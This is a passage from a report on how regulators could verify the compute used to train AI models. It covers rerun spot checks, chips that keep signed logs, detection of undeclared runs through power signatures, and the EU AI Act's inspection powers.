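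If a share f of the segments doesn't match the record, checking k of them at random finds at least one mismatch with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Suppose the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP run has 10,000 segments. If a tenth of them don't match, 30 checks will find a mismatch 96% of the time. If only 1% don't match, reaching a similar probability takes about 300 checks. Those checks would use 3% of the original compute, or roughly a day on the same 8,000 chips.

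Storage is a harder problem. *SciCheck* lets a developer delete most saved states after each full pass over the data, but language models often train in only one or two passes. Each saved state of a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 1.2 terabytes, so the developer would have to keep about 12 petabytes or publish fingerprints more often.

Reruns also don't match the original exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how the work is arranged. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients (the corrections calculated for the weights) and uses tests to decide how much variation to tolerate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reruns small parts of a fine-tuning job inside a protected area of a processor, so that customers can check the work without seeing the model.

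An unbroken chain of records from the random starting weights to the released model covers all the compute that updated the weights. The Commission's cumulative figure also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and developers would need separate records for that.

A cryptographic proof would let a verifier confirm the arithmetic without repeating it. According to *OVIG*, such proofs are still too resource-intensive and difficult to use for routine training of large models.

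### Chips that keep signed logs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a small secure processor to each AI chip. Whenever the chip produces an intermediate result, the secure processor attaches a signed receipt stating the number of operations used to compute it. Tracing the receipts back to the random starting weights gives the total number of operations used to train the model.

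The receipts have to record which results each operation contributed to, or the total will be too high. Suppose one chip uses 10 units of compute on a result, and two others each use 5 more building on it. The receipts of those two chips come to 15 units each, or 30 together, but the three chips used only 20 because the first chip's 10 units are counted twice.

This hardware doesn't exist at scale. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that building it into new chips would take one to four years, and that those chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. Counting from the report's publication in April 2025, the replacement would be complete between 2029 and 2033. Petrie and Aarne want deployment by 2027, which only add-on devices, firmware or software could meet. Mithril Security and EQTY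 Lab are working on software that uses existing security features to record how a model was trained.

Chips such as the H100 already have some features that could help verify AI workloads, including secret keys fixed during manufacture and the ability to confirm which firmware is running. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), using them to verify workloads to a regulator's standard still "requires R&D". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead describes recording equipment outside the chips that logs the data entering and leaving a cluster, giving inspectors raw evidence for later checks.

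Experts disagree widely about whether hardware could ever provide proof that rival governments would accept. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports opinions ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### Runs that nobody declared

To find undeclared runs, a regulator has to start with the chips. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large clusters from public announcements, chip sales or satellite images. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. At 35% utilization, a cluster that size reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would reach in the same time, so EU regulators would need to map clusters of that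 size too.

Electricity use may also help show whether a site is training models. Training repeats the same step, so power rises and falls in a regular rhythm that serving many users doesn't produce. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a statistical test for this pattern in a facility's total power, with example rhythms of 0.9 cycles per second for training and 0.5 for fine-tuning. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) works at the level of a single chip, using recordings of the current drawn by an H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Neither signal gives a FLOP total for a model.

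### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request a developer's technical documentation, which includes training compute, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer can also lead to fines, which can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

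If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The evaluators' access can include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and anything else the developer's employees can use. With the weights and code, an evaluator could count the active parameters, N, in 6ND. The number of training tokens, D, would still have to come from the developer's records.

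The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects developers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which involves calculating compute. Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents.

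The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

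As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly audited or contested a compute figure. The nearest precedent is Epoch AI's review of DeepSeek-V3, which tested whether the reported chip-hours implied a believable utilization rate. Epoch AI could make this check only because DeepSeek had published its chip-hours, token count and model design.
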